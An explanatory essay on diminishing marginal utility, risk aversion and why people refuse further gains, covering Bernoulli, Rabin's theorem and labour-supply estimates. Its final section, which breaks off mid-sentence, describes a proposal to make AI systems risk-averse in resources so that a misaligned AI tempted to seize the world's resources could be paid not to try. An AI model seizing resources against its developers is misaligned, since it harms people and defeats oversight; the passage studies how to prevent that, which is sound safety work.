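# Beyond diminishing marginal utility: what limits an agent's pursuit of gain

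## What has to be explained when someone turns down more?

Diminishing marginal utility is the principle that each further dollar adds less utility for its owner than the one before. Economists use it to explain why people buy insurance and avoid large gambles. It also gives the usual explanation for why someone would turn down more money or power, namely that the extra is worth little to her. Philosophers and decision theorists have offered other explanations. She may already have all she wants, care about the people who would lose from her gain, or think that some ways of getting rich are wrong, however much they bring in.

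One set of offers makes the differences easier to see. A person has $1 million. She can gain another $10 million in any of five ways:

1. as a free gift;
2. for ten years of hard work;
3. on the toss of a fair coin, which costs her $950,000 if it goes against her;
4. by secretly taking $10,000 from each of 1,000 villagers, who have $11,000 each;
5. by secretly taking the whole sum from a billionaire.

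Most people would presumably take the gift, and many would refuse one or more of the other offers. "Secretly" means that nobody will find out, so fear of prison or disgrace cannot be her reason for leaving the villagers or the billionaire alone. Offers 1, 2, 4 and 5 all leave her with exactly $11 million, so if she takes the gift but will not rob the billionaire, the size of her fortune cannot explain the difference. The coin toss leaves her with either $11 million or $50,000. Her average gain is $4.525 million, so a risk-neutral person, who values a gamble at its average payout, would toss the coin. Someone who values a gamble at less than its average payout is risk-averse.

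### Marginal utility and Bernoulli's logarithm

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the outcomes are amounts of wealth, marginal utility is how much one more dollar adds to that number. If marginal utility diminishes, the graph of utility against wealth is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises.

The idea entered the theory of gambling in 1738, when the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli challenged the rule that a gamble is worth its average payout. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (English translation 1954), he imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average payout is 10,000 ducats, yet Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price.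 If both are right, the ticket cannot have the same value for everyone. Bernoulli concluded that people should value a gamble by averaging the benefit they would get from each prize, rather than the prizes themselves.

To make this exact he needed a formula for the benefit. He supposed that a very small gain *dx* brings a benefit *dy* that is proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to the wealth *x* already in hand:

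*dy* = *b* · *dx* / *x*

where *b* is a constant. Adding up these small steps from a starting fortune *a* to a larger fortune *x* gives *y* = *b* log(*x*/*a*). This is logarithmic utility, and its main property is that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount. By this formula the lottery ticket is worth about 1,318 ducats to a man who has 100, and about 9,545 to a man who has 100,000, so the sale at 9,000 suits them both.

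Bernoulli's argument for this particular curve is rather thin, because it comes close to restating the hypothesis. He compared a man who has 100,000 ducats with a man who has 100,000 half-ducats, each drawing an income in proportion, and thought it clear that a ducat means to the richer man what a half-ducat means to the poorer. The curve worked much better on a puzzle posed by his cousin Nicolas. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if that takes one throw, two if it takes two, four if it takes three, and so on. Each possible ending contributes half a ducat to the average payout, and since there are infinitely many endings, the average is infinite. Yet nobody sensible would give even 20 ducats to play. On the logarithmic formula, the game is worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about four to someone with 100 ducats and about six to someone with 1,000.

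With *b* set to 1 and natural logarithms, going from $1 million to $2 million adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to utility. Going from $1 billion to $1.001 billion, also a $1 million gain, adds ln 1.001, or about 0.001. Someone with $1 billion would need another $1 billion to gain the same 0.693.

| Wealth before the gain | Utility added by $1 million | Utility added by $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.693 | 2.398 |
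| $10 million | 0.095 | 0.693 |
| $100 million | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| $1 billion | 0.001 | 0.010 |

These figures do not follow from the general principle alone. Gabriel Cramer, a Genevan mathematician whose 1728 letter Bernoulli quotes, had tried the square root of wealth instead of the logarithm, so that 40 million ducats give twice the satisfaction of 10 million. That curve is also concave, but on it the extra million counts only about 26 times as much at $1 million as at $1 billion, compared with nearly 700 times on the logarithmic curve.

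Bernoulli also qualified his rule in two ways that people who borrow the formula tend to forget. First, he counted earning power as wealth. A beggar who takes in ten ducats a year, he wrote, would be unlikely to accept 50 ducats on condition that he never beg or work again. So a woman who loses $950,000 but keeps a well-paid profession has much more than $50,000 by his definition. Second, he allowed exceptions, though he thought them very rare. A rich prisoner who needs another 2,000 ducats to buy his freedom may value that sum more than a poorer man does.

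### Two senses of "utility"

Whether the table implies that another million does a billionaire almost no good depends on what its numbers measure. "Utility" has two senses that writers often don't distinguish.

"Utility" can mean the benefit a person gets from an outcome, above all how good it feels. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used the word for pleasure or happiness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Decision theorists today mostly use it for a number that represents preferences. If an agent prefers one outcome to another, the first gets the higher number, but the number doesn't measure how good either would feel. Agents also have preferences between gambles. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved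 that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function on which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish "experienced utility", which is felt, from "decision utility", which is inferred from choices. Their example is a patient with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so their decision utility is equal even though their experienced utility differs.

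Amnesia is unusual, but attitudes to risk can create the same gap in people with normal memories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but puts great weight on being sure of a minimum. Like the second drinker, a miser can enjoy each dollar exactly as much as the last and still refuse to gamble. Suppose a logarithmic curve fits his choices. Once he has a billion dollars, another million adds only 0.001 to his utility on that curve, though he enjoys it just as much as he enjoyed going from one million to two. Reading the table as a record of his feelings would therefore understate his enjoyment of the later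 million, relative to the earlier one, by a factor of nearly 700.

In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome argues that economists made this mistake for decades because the ambiguous word misled them. (He calls the first sense a person's "good" or "wellbeing", which need not be a feeling.) Bernoulli wrote in Latin, and his term was *emolumentum*, which the 1954 translation renders as "utility" and Broome would translate as "benefit". Bernoulli assumed that people should value a gamble at its average benefit, but Broome thinks they need not. An hour of philosophy for certain may be better for someone than an even chance of two hours or none, even if every hour is equally good. Broome also cites a warning from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who pointed out in 1951 that one could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale by its square and describe the same person as maximising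 the expected square root of the new number. Her choices between gambles don't show that either scale is the measure of her welfare. Treating the usual scale as that measure would let people's tastes for gambling determine how society should distribute income.

Mixing the senses also confuses comparisons between people. "A million dollars does more for her than for the billionaire" is a sensible and probably true claim about benefit, but it has no clear meaning as a claim about preference numbers, because each person's numbers come only from that person's own preferences and so share no common scale. Bernoulli avoided the difficulty by considering one individual at different levels of wealth.

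The most important confusion for the five offers is about what utility explains. Suppose she leaves the villagers alone, and someone says that robbing them must have had lower utility for her. In the preference sense this is true by definition, whether she acted from pity, principle or laziness, so it explains nothing. In the felt sense it means that she would have felt worse after robbing them, which may be false. It is easy to establish the first claim and then assume the second without evidence. Expected utility theory does not require selfish preferences, so a woman who gets no further pleasure from money may still want $10 million very much in order to give it away.

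Popular statements of the usual explanation also shift between different points. An essay that the economics site Econlib published in August 2026 starts with Carl Menger's nineteenth-century account, in which people put the first unit of a good to its most urgent use and later units to less urgent ones. It then moves to satisfaction that fades with each new possession, and from there to the virtue of knowing "when enough is enough". The first is a claim about priorities, the second is a claim about feelings and the third is advice, and each needs its own support.

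Researchers have measured the two kinds of utility separately and found that they are related. In *Individual Differences in Subjective Utility and Risk Preferences*, subjects rated their satisfaction after each outcome of a decision task. The ratings flattened as the winnings grew, and subjects whose ratings flattened more also tended to avoid risk more, as Bernoulli would have expected. Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016), in *Models of Affective Decision Making*, likewise found that feelings flattened as the amounts rose. But their subjects gave losses more weight than gains when choosing and not in how they felt, so feelings alone could not fully explain their choices.

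The evidence on how much the very rich benefit from more money comes mostly from surveys. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* describes Matthew Killingsworth's comparison of more than 33,000 working Americans with two groups of wealthy people. He found that average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 at low incomes and close to 6 among the wealthiest. This is a correlation across different people, and it doesn't show which gambles any of them would take.

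### Four things a limit can apply to

"She doesn't want more" and "she wouldn't do that for money" both describe limits, but limits on different things.

A limit can apply to how much an agent wants. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985), the philosopher Michael Slote discusses the fairy-tale hero who has a single wish and asks only for enough money to live comfortably, knowing he could ask for more and be better off. Such a person might turn down even the free gift.

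The limit can apply to the effort or risk the agent will bear. She would like the $11 million but thinks getting it takes too much work or risk. Changing the terms can change her answer. She might refuse ten years of work for $10 million but agree to two years, or refuse the coin toss unless the possible loss is cut to $100,000.

A limit on the pursuit of gain can also apply to the means an agent will use. Chris Tucker, in *How to think about satisficing* (2016), contrasts two people who both pass over the better of two options. Suzy chooses the lesser option because it already gives her what she really wants. Mary wants as much good as she can get, but she rejects the better option because, for instance, it would violate someone's rights. The two choices can look identical to an observer. If the same gain violated no one's rights, Mary would take it, but Suzy still might not.

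Finally, a limit can apply to how much the agent may hold. A law that capped fortunes at $5 million would stop her from keeping most of the gift, wages or winnings, however honestly she got them and however much she wanted them. She might also accept such a cap as a moral rule, even if no law required it.

A person can have any of these limits without the others. A thief who steals exactly what he needs for a quiet retirement has limited wants and few scruples about means. A trader who works hundred-hour weeks for ever more money but would never cheat a client has scruples about means but no limit on wants.

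### The candidate explanations

Economists first turn to diminishing marginal utility as an explanation. The economist Matthew Rabin, in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), grants that it probably accounts for much of people's dislike of very large financial risks, and notes that it is the only possible explanation of risk aversion within expected utility theory. Two related assumptions are stronger. Under bounded utility, more money may always add some utility, but the total never passes a fixed ceiling. Under satiation, more money adds nothing past a certain point. A distaste for risk itself, like the miser's, could separately explain refusing the coin toss, and the burden of the labour may be enough to explain refusing the ten years of work.

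Someone who satisfices, choosing an option that is good enough despite knowing of a better one, could decline any of the five, including the gift. In the thefts, the agent may give the victims' welfare some weight alongside her own, in which case it matters that the villagers would have $1,000 left each and the billionaire $990 million. Or she may recognise a side constraint, a limit on which acts she may perform in pursuing any goal, and refuse to steal from either. Several of these motives can operate at once. Someone who leaves the villagers' money alone may pity them and also think theft wrong, and she may have felt little temptation because she already had $1 million.

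## Does diminishing marginal utility ever tell an agent to stop?

The free gift and the ten years of work involve no gamble and no victim, so they show most clearly what diminishing marginal utility can do by itself. The principle leaves open whether the value of a further dollar ever reaches zero, and curves of quite different shapes satisfy it. With *w* for wealth in millions of dollars, three of them are:

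- *u* = ln *w*, Bernoulli's curve, which keeps flattening but has no ceiling;
- *u* = 1 − *e*⁻ᵃʷ, which also rises for ever but never reaches 1 (the larger the constant *a*, the sooner it gets close);
- *u* = *w* − *w*²/(2*w*∗), which stops rising at *w*∗, the satiation point, and stays level from there on.

Suppose a person with $1 million receives three gifts of $10 million, one after another. In the table, *a* is 0.2 and *w*∗ is $15 million. The units are arbitrary, so the numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows.

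| Curve | Utility added by first gift | By second gift | By third gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 2.398 | 0.647 | 0.389 |
| Bounded | 0.708 | 0.096 | 0.013 |
| Satiated | 6.000 | 0.533 | 0 |

She has a reason to accept in every case except the zero in the corner, where she is indifferent because she has no reason to accept or refuse. The woman in the five offers would be indifferent to the first gift only if her satiation point were $1 million or less.

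When gains are certain and free, the amount of curvature makes no difference. Any curve that always rises gives $11 million more utility than $1 million, even if only slightly more, so the agent takes the larger sum. The ceiling on the bounded curve matters only when the agent has to weigh the gain against something else, such as a risk of loss or hard work.

The satiated curve has to stay level above $15 million because a person who has no use for a second $15 million can leave it in the bank. If the formula continued past that point, her utility would fall, reaching zero again at $30 million, as if she had nothing. Extra wealth can make her worse off only if having it has some drawback for her.

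Bernoulli thought it highly probable that any increase in wealth, however small, adds some utility, which rules out satiation. Cramer, by contrast, first supposed that a sensible man would treat all sums above 2²⁴ ducats, about 16.8 million, as equal. Below that figure he let every ducat add the same utility, so marginal utility stayed constant and then fell straight to zero. He soon admitted that 100 million ducats do give more satisfaction than 10 million, and switched to a square-root function, under which more money always adds utility.

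### When the money has to be earned

When a person has to work for money, each extra dollar takes effort. How soon that effort stops being worthwhile depends on how fast marginal utility falls, which economists usually measure with a single number, *g*. If a person has *c* to spend, the marginal utility of a dollar is *c*⁻ᵍ, so each time spending doubles, the value of a further dollar falls by a factor of 2ᵍ. Economists call *g* the coefficient of relative risk aversion because the name comes from the study of gambles, but this meaning of *g* doesn't depend on gambles.

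In a telephone survey for *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) asked Americans which would make a bigger difference: $1,000 to a family with their income, or $4,000 to a similar family with twice their income. Anyone who thinks the two would matter equally has a *g* of 2 on this measure. On Bernoulli's curve, *g* is 1, and $2,000 to the richer family would matter as much as $1,000 to the other. If *g* is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

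Suppose a person with no other income works *h* hours at *p* dollars an hour and spends the *ph* dollars she earns. Each hour is harder than the last, so the disutility of one more hour is *k* · *h*ᵐ, where *k* and *m* are positive constants. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) uses the same model, in different notation, to explain why working hours have fallen over the long run.

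One more hour brings in *p* dollars, each worth (*ph*)⁻ᵍ to her. She does best to keep adding hours until the benefit of the next one has fallen to its cost:

*p* · (*ph*)⁻ᵍ = *k* · *h*ᵐ

Collecting the hours on one side gives

*h*ᵍ⁺ᵐ = *p*¹⁻ᵍ / *k*

The rate of pay enters only through *p*¹⁻ᵍ. When *g* is 1, that term is *p*⁰, which equals 1 whatever the pay, so her best number of hours does not depend on it. As pay rises, she works less if *g* is above 1, because the exponent is negative, and more if *g* is below 1.

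Suppose *m* is 1, and someone who chooses to work 2,000 hours a year at $50 an hour has her pay doubled.

| *g* | Hours at $50 | Hours at $100 | Earnings at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 2,520 | $252,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,587 | $159,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1,260 | $126,000 |

The last column shows that she ends up with more than the $100,000 she had before, even at a *g* of 5, where the value of a dollar falls to a thirty-second of what it was each time spending doubles. She takes some of her raise as leisure, but in this model earnings always rise with pay, however large *g* is.

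Economists separate a worker's response to a raise into two opposing effects. An hour off now means giving up more pay, which favours work (the substitution effect). The raise also makes her richer at her existing hours, so she needs the next dollar less, which favours leisure (the income effect). Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, calculates that a 1 per cent raise increases the benefit of an extra hour by 1 per cent through the first effect and reduces it by *g* per cent through the second. The net change is (1 − *g*) per cent, so the effects cancel exactly on Bernoulli's logarithmic curve, where *g* = 1.

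If part of her spending comes from savings, a 1 per cent raise increases her total spending by less than 1 per cent, so the income effect is weaker. Chetty shows that hours then fall as pay rises only when *g* exceeds 1 plus the ratio of unearned to earned income. He puts that ratio at one half for the United States as a whole, which raises the cutoff to 1.5. A lump sum of unearned money, however, has an income effect with nothing to offset it, so it makes her want to work less at any *g* above zero. Once she has accepted offer 1, she therefore has less reason to accept offer 2.

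Chetty also used working hours to estimate how fast marginal utility falls. If it fell very fast, people would cut their hours sharply whenever their pay went up, and they don't. From 33 sets of estimates of how hours respond to pay and to unearned income, he calculated a mean *g* of 0.71. This assumes that spending is worth the same to people however much they work. If they value spending more highly when they work more, they might keep up their hours despite a high *g*. Chetty allowed for this using evidence on how far people's spending drops when they lose their jobs or their health, and the mean rose to 0.97, with an upper bound of about 2. Boppart and Krusell need a value somewhat above 1 to explain a slow decline in hours over more than a century. Both papers therefore put the curve fairly near Bernoulli's, in which marginal utility falls much too slowly to make people stop working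 as they get richer.

These are estimates of utility in the preference sense. Ahuvia's *If money doesn't make us happy, why do we act as if it does?* (2008) criticises the economist Arnold Kling for conflating this sense with happiness. Kling had argued that if income above $20,000 a year brought little more happiness, people earning more than that would work less. That follows only if happiness is their reason for working.

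### Ten years for $10 million

Under Offer 2, she can't choose her hours. She must accept or refuse the full ten years, so she has to compare the utility of the whole $10 million with the utility she would lose by giving up the decade. On the logarithmic curve, the money adds 2.398 to her utility if she starts with $1 million. If giving up the decade would lose her 1 unit on the same scale, she accepts. If she had $10 million already, the same pay would add only 0.693 and she would refuse. She would start refusing once her initial wealth exceeded about $5.8 million.

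Here diminishing marginal utility does explain why her answer changes. The job, the salary and her dislike of the work are the same, but she is richer. Her refusal at $1 million would be weaker evidence of diminishing marginal utility, because someone who valued every dollar equally would also turn the job down if she hated it enough. And if her utility is logarithmic, she would have to hate the job enough to give up about $909,000 of her $1 million rather than do the ten years unpaid.

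Whether the curve has a ceiling now matters too. On the logarithmic curve, some salary would always get her to work, but it grows in proportion to her wealth. If the decade lowers her utility by 1 unit, that salary is about $1.7 million for someone with $1 million and $1.7 billion for someone with $1 billion. On the bounded curve, there may be no such salary. With *a* at 0.2, a person with $10 million has only 0.135 of utility left to gain, however much she is paid. If the decade lowers her utility by 0.5 on that scale, no offer is high enough. The same can happen on curves with a constant *g* above 1, because they also have a ceiling.

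Diminishing marginal utility can lead an agent to turn down ten more years of work at any price, which is the closest it comes to giving her a reason to stop. But she would take the money if the same employer offered to pay her and let her stay at home. The curve can therefore explain a refusal of offer 2, but not of offer 1.

### A fortune as a burden

People who would decline the gift often say that a fortune brings trouble. Relatives ask for loans, friends become envious, and the recipient has little reason left to get up in the morning. In *When too much is not enough*, an essay on inherited wealth, Schoenberg bases a version of this argument on equity theory, the view in psychology that people want what they receive to be in proportion to what they contribute. An heir has contributed nothing, so she has to justify the money to herself and to others, and the larger the sum, the harder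 that is. If she also gives up working, she loses the self-respect and the company that a job provides.

Schoenberg admits that the research is sparse. He cites one study in which small inheritances raised people's reported well-being and larger ones did not, but much of his other evidence is anecdotal. In Killingsworth's survey, the wealthiest groups were the most satisfied with their lives, which suggests that the troubles of wealth don't usually outweigh its benefits, although the survey did not look separately at people who hadn't earned their money. Still, some people may well find a fortune a burden, and the reply would explain why they turn it down.

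An agent may refuse more money because holding it brings trouble, whether or not her marginal utility from money diminishes. Suppose she has $1 million and is offered $10 million more. If her utility is ln *w*, where *w* is her wealth in millions of dollars, she accepts this gift and any other. If each million she holds also brings worry and awkwardness that lower her utility by 0.25, her total utility is ln *w* − 0.25*w*, which is highest at $4 million. She would then accept a gift of $3 million, but she refuses the $10 million because she would be slightly worse off with $11 million than with $1 million. If instead her marginal utility is constant, with every million adding 1 to her utility and bringing trouble that subtracts 1.1, she refuses a gift of any size.

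Curvature still affects the point at which worry outweighs the benefit of more money. On the logarithmic curve, the benefit of the next million keeps shrinking, so even a small constant cost per million eventually exceeds it. On a straight line, the cost exceeds the benefit either from the first dollar or never. Curvature played the same part in the choice about work, where the cost was effort rather than worry.

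The trouble also has to come from accepting the money rather than from keeping it, because otherwise she could take it and give it away the next day. Accepting it could cause trouble even then, since she would have to choose whom to disappoint, and people would know she had once had $10 million. But this is a more specific claim than "money isn't everything", and anyone who gives this reason for refusing should be able to say what the trouble would be.

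Schoenberg's argument also implies that if effort justifies a fortune, $10 million in wages is free of the burden that comes with a $10 million gift. A woman who felt this strongly enough could refuse the gift and instead work ten years for the same amount. No utility curve over wealth alone could produce that choice, since the work takes a decade and leaves her no richer than the gift would.

### What the money is for

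All of this treats utility as a function of money, but people mostly want money for what they can do with it. Another dollar is worth as much as the best use still left for it, and someone who has run out of things to buy for herself may have plenty of other uses in mind. In notes on a Pomona College class about the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, one student suggests there must be a point after which more money can't buy anything new. Another disagrees, because there is always influence to buy, people to control and charities to fund.

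The second student's point changes the numbers a lot. Suppose a woman gets ln *c* from spending *c* million dollars on herself, and 0.2 from each million she spends on a cause she cares about. She spends the first $5 million on herself, because until then the next million adds more than 0.2 there. She spends the rest on the cause, where each million adds 0.2 however many she has already spent. Under Bernoulli's formula, a billionaire gains 0.001 from another million. If this woman is a billionaire, she gains 200 times as much, even though she values spending on herself just as the formula assumes.

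Returns to a cause can diminish too. A village library, for example, needs only so many books. But many causes are so large compared with any one person's contribution that returns barely diminish over the amount she can give. Suppose the good done by a cause grows with the logarithm of its total budget, and the budget is $1 billion. A second gift of $10 million then does about 1 per cent less good than the first. If a person with $1 million keeps the money for herself instead, and her utility grows with the logarithm of her wealth, the second $10 million adds 73 per cent less than the first.

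The survey by Kimball and colleagues is weak evidence against this. Its median estimates of *g* ranged from 0.6 for decisions about when to spend to 13.2 for altruism, and the higher figure would mean that the appeal of giving fades extremely fast. But the altruism questions were about parents giving to their own grown-up children, who can need only so much help, whereas a charity can move on to the next person. Fewer than a hundred respondents were eligible to answer those questions.

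Status works differently because it depends on what other people have. Schoenberg quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that men want to be richer than other men, rather than rich, and describes a survey in which half of 257 people preferred an income of $50,000 where others earned $25,000 to one of $100,000 where others earned $200,000. If a person cares about her rank, an extra million can move her past many rivals or none, depending on how close together they are. Once she reaches the top, more money can't raise her rank, but it can again if someone overtakes her, so no fixed sum secures her position. Ahuvia suggests that evolution gave people a drive for prestige that is partly independent of their wish to be happy and persists when more money stops making them happier. This is speculative, but it would help explain why some people keep accumulating money they will never spend.

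The marginal utility of power can even increase. An investor who wants to control a company gets little of what she wants from the first 10 per cent of its voting shares, and perhaps not much more from the next 30. The few shares that take her from 49 per cent to 51 may be worth more to her than all the others she owns.

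## Does diminishing marginal utility explain why people refuse to gamble for vast gains?

Offer 3 is the coin toss, which pays $10 million or costs $950,000. Diminishing marginal utility gives extra weight to a gamble's possible losses, so it should explain refusals of this offer better than refusals of the others.

If each dollar is worth less to a person than the one before, the next $100 she might win is worth less to her than the last $100 she already has. An even chance of winning or losing $100 therefore lowers her expected utility, even though on average she loses no money. If her utility curve bends downwards throughout, the expected utility of any gamble is lower than the utility of getting its average payout for certain, so she is always risk-averse.

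On Bernoulli's logarithmic curve, winning the toss adds 2.398 to her utility and losing it subtracts 2.996. The expected change is

½ × 2.398 − ½ × 2.996 ≈ −0.30

so she refuses, although the average gain is about $4.5 million. A compulsory toss would be as bad for her as a certain loss of about $258,000.

It is a close call, though. She would accept if the possible loss were $900,000 instead of $950,000, or if she were slightly richer. For someone with *w* million dollars, the toss raises expected utility whenever (*w* + 10)(*w* − 0.95) is greater than *w*², which is true when *w* is above about 1.05. Bernoulli counted earning power as wealth, so future pay worth another $50,000 would be enough to make her accept, and almost anyone with a job has that. On this curve, refusing makes sense only if losing would leave her with just $50,000, including the value of her future pay.

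With a steeper curve, she refuses more firmly. If *g* is 2, roughly the upper limit of Chetty's estimates from working hours, the value of a further dollar falls to a quarter each time wealth doubles. She then refuses until her wealth, including earning power, reaches about $2.1 million. A ceiling on utility doesn't by itself make anyone refuse. With the bounded and satiated curves used for the three gifts, she would toss the coin in both cases, because neither curve is very steep between $50,000 and $1 million.

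So diminishing marginal utility is a good explanation of why a retired woman with no other income turns down offer 3, but a poor explanation of why a 35-year-old surgeon with the same savings does. The surgeon may dislike risk for its own sake, or she may be loss averse, meaning that she minds a loss more than she would enjoy an equal gain. Someone who wants the money for a large charitable cause may hardly discount the gamble.

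### Prizes without limit

A larger prize would also change her mind. On the logarithmic curve, $19 million is enough to make the toss acceptable at even odds. Some prize is always enough at worse odds too, but it soon becomes enormous. With one chance in 100 of winning, the prize in dollars would have to be a 135-digit number.

The St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every toss until the coin lands heads, exploits this feature. Bernoulli's curve gave the original game a modest value. But *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that bigger prizes bring the paradox back. A version in an older edition of the entry pays $100 if heads comes on the first toss, $10,000 on the second, $100 million on the third, and so on, squaring the prize each time. In logarithms to base 10, those prizes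 have utilities of 2, 4 and 8. Their probabilities are ½, ¼ and ⅛, so each possible ending adds 1 to the expected utility. There are infinitely many possible endings, so the expected utility is infinite. A person with logarithmic utility should therefore give up all but her last cent to play, even though she would win just $100 half the time.

The same trick works with any unbounded utility function, because for every toss there is some prize with a high enough utility. It fails with a bounded one, because if no prize has a utility above 1, the gamble's expected utility can't be above 1 either. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational agent's utility function should be bounded.

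Some philosophers dismiss the game because no bank could pay the larger prizes. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that if a player gives even a tiny probability to the bank's keeping its promise, the expected utility is still infinite, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite.

A ceiling on utility has odd consequences of its own. On the earlier bounded curve, 1 − *e*⁻ᵃʷ with *a* at 0.2, a woman with $30 million has a utility of 0.9975, so no amount of extra money could add more than 0.0025. She would turn down any prize that came with a 1 per cent risk of losing everything she has. That is understandable for someone with $30 million. It would be much stranger if only $300 were at stake, and Rabin's theorem concerns people who would have to behave that way over sums of that size.

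### From small bets to large ones

Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. If they do so because of the diminishing marginal utility of wealth, and would do so at any level of wealth, then they must also turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any sum, however large. Rabin proved this in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000).

The proof needs only arithmetic. Let *r* be the utility that a person would lose if she lost $10.

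1. She rejects the bet, so gaining $11 would add at most *r* to her utility.
2. With that $11 in hand she would reject the bet again. A second $11 would therefore add no more than the last $10 of the first $11 did. Those were the least valuable ten of the eleven dollars, so they added at most 10/11 of *r*.
3. Each further $11 adds at most 10/11 as much as the $11 before it. However much she gains, the total stays below *r* × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …), which is 11*r*.
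4. Now suppose she loses money instead. The first $10 costs her *r*, and the second costs at least as much, because dollars are worth more to her when she has fewer of them.
5. Having lost $20, she would still reject the bet, so losing a third $10 would hurt at least as much as regaining $11 would help. Each of those eleven dollars is worth, on average, at least a tenth of *r*. The third $10 therefore costs at least 1.1*r*.
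6. By the same reasoning the cost of each $10 rises by at least a tenth for every further $20 she loses. Ten losses of $10 cost at least 2*r* × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴), or about 12.2*r*.

Losing $100 lowers her utility by at least 12.2*r* and no gain raises it by more than 11*r*, so she refuses the bet even if the prize is a billion dollars. Nobody behaves this way, so Rabin concluded that diminishing marginal utility of wealth can't explain why people turn down small bets.

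She need not reject the small bet at every level of wealth. Suppose she turns down even odds of losing $100 or gaining $110 whenever she has between $100 and $300,000. Rabin calculated that at $290,000 she must then also turn down even odds of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

The theorem doesn't apply to Bernoulli's curve because people who have that curve accept the small bets. With logarithmic utility, anyone with more than $110 accepts an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. At $1 million, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 has an average gain of $5, and she would value it at only about half a cent less than that. With this curve, she refuses offer 3 but is practically risk-neutral over $100. If she refuses both offer 3 and the $100 bet, something else must explain at least the smaller refusal, and it may contribute to the larger one too.

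### Total wealth or separate gains

Rabin's theorem assumes that utility depends on a person's total wealth. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2006), object that expected utility theory doesn't require this. Its axioms don't specify what the prizes are, so an agent could assign utility to the gain or loss from each bet, counted from zero. They construct such a utility function for an agent who rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth. She would still risk $1,680 for an even chance of about $3,412, which seems sensible. Rabin's argument doesn't apply to her because it relies on a person moving along a single utility curve as her wealth changes, and this agent starts again from zero with every bet.

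This defence of expected utility theory is sound, but it gives up the usual explanation. If the agent's utility depends only on what she wins or loses, her existing $1 million does not enter the calculation, so it cannot be why she refuses. Cox and Sadiraj also describe a function that takes starting wealth and income as two separate inputs. Wealth can then affect her attitude to risk, but no longer simply by making each extra dollar worth less than the last.

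Cox and Sadiraj also argue that the rival theory has similarly implausible implications. Rabin favoured an explanation based on loss aversion, which is central to prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Suppose someone prefers any certain sum above $75 to an even chance of $75 less or $110 more. Cox and Sadiraj show that, with the usual estimates of how people weigh probabilities, prospect theory then implies that she prefers a certain $6,000 to an even chance of $4,000 or a fortune of any size. Every outcome here is a gain, so loss aversion can't be the cause. They leave it to experiments to determine whether anyone has the first preference.

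Experimenters have since tested Rabin's premise that people go on rejecting small bets as their wealth changes. In *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* (2017), Harrison, Lau and colleagues gave 590 students at an American university 28 choices each between a certain sum and a risky alternative that paid slightly more on average. One choice was between $15 for certain and an even chance of $7 or $25. Another added $120 to each amount, so that students chose between $135 for certain and an even chance of $127 or $145. The students chose the safe option about 68 per cent of the time when the certain sum was $15, and about 33 per cent when it was $135. So the premise failed for these students, if the money offered in the experiment counts as part of their wealth. Harrison and colleagues expect that other groups might differ. Their design followed earlier work by Cox and Sadiraj, who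 had also helped run comparable experiments in Calcutta and at a European casino.

The result doesn't support the wealth curve either. An extra $120 hardly changes a student's total wealth, which includes her savings and what she will earn after graduating. On Bernoulli's curve, a student worth $20,000 would value the bet of losing $8 or gaining $10 at about a fifth of a cent below its expected value, and would accept it with either $15 or $135 in front of her. The students seem to have compared the $8 loss with the sum in front of them, so it looked large beside $15 but not beside $135.

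Rabin's argument still shows that anyone whose utility depends on total wealth, and who rejects small bets over a wide range of wealth, must make absurd choices when the stakes are large. Since people don't make those choices, they don't meet both conditions. Either way, the wealth curve doesn't explain their caution over $10, but it can explain caution over a fortune. In offer 3, she could lose 95 per cent of what she has, and the curve bends enough over that range to affect her choice.

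### Seizing the world's resources

Rabin presented the person who won't risk $100 for any prize as an absurdity, but the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill would like AI developers to build systems with similar preferences. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, they propose training AI systems so that money and computing power have steeply diminishing marginal utility for them. They worry that an AI with goals its developers did not intend might try to seize control of the world's resources to pursue those goals. If it were risk-averse enough, people could pay it a small amount not to try. In support, they note that few people ever try to seize the whole world, and suggest that risk aversion in resources may well be much of the reason.

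The utility function they use as an example is

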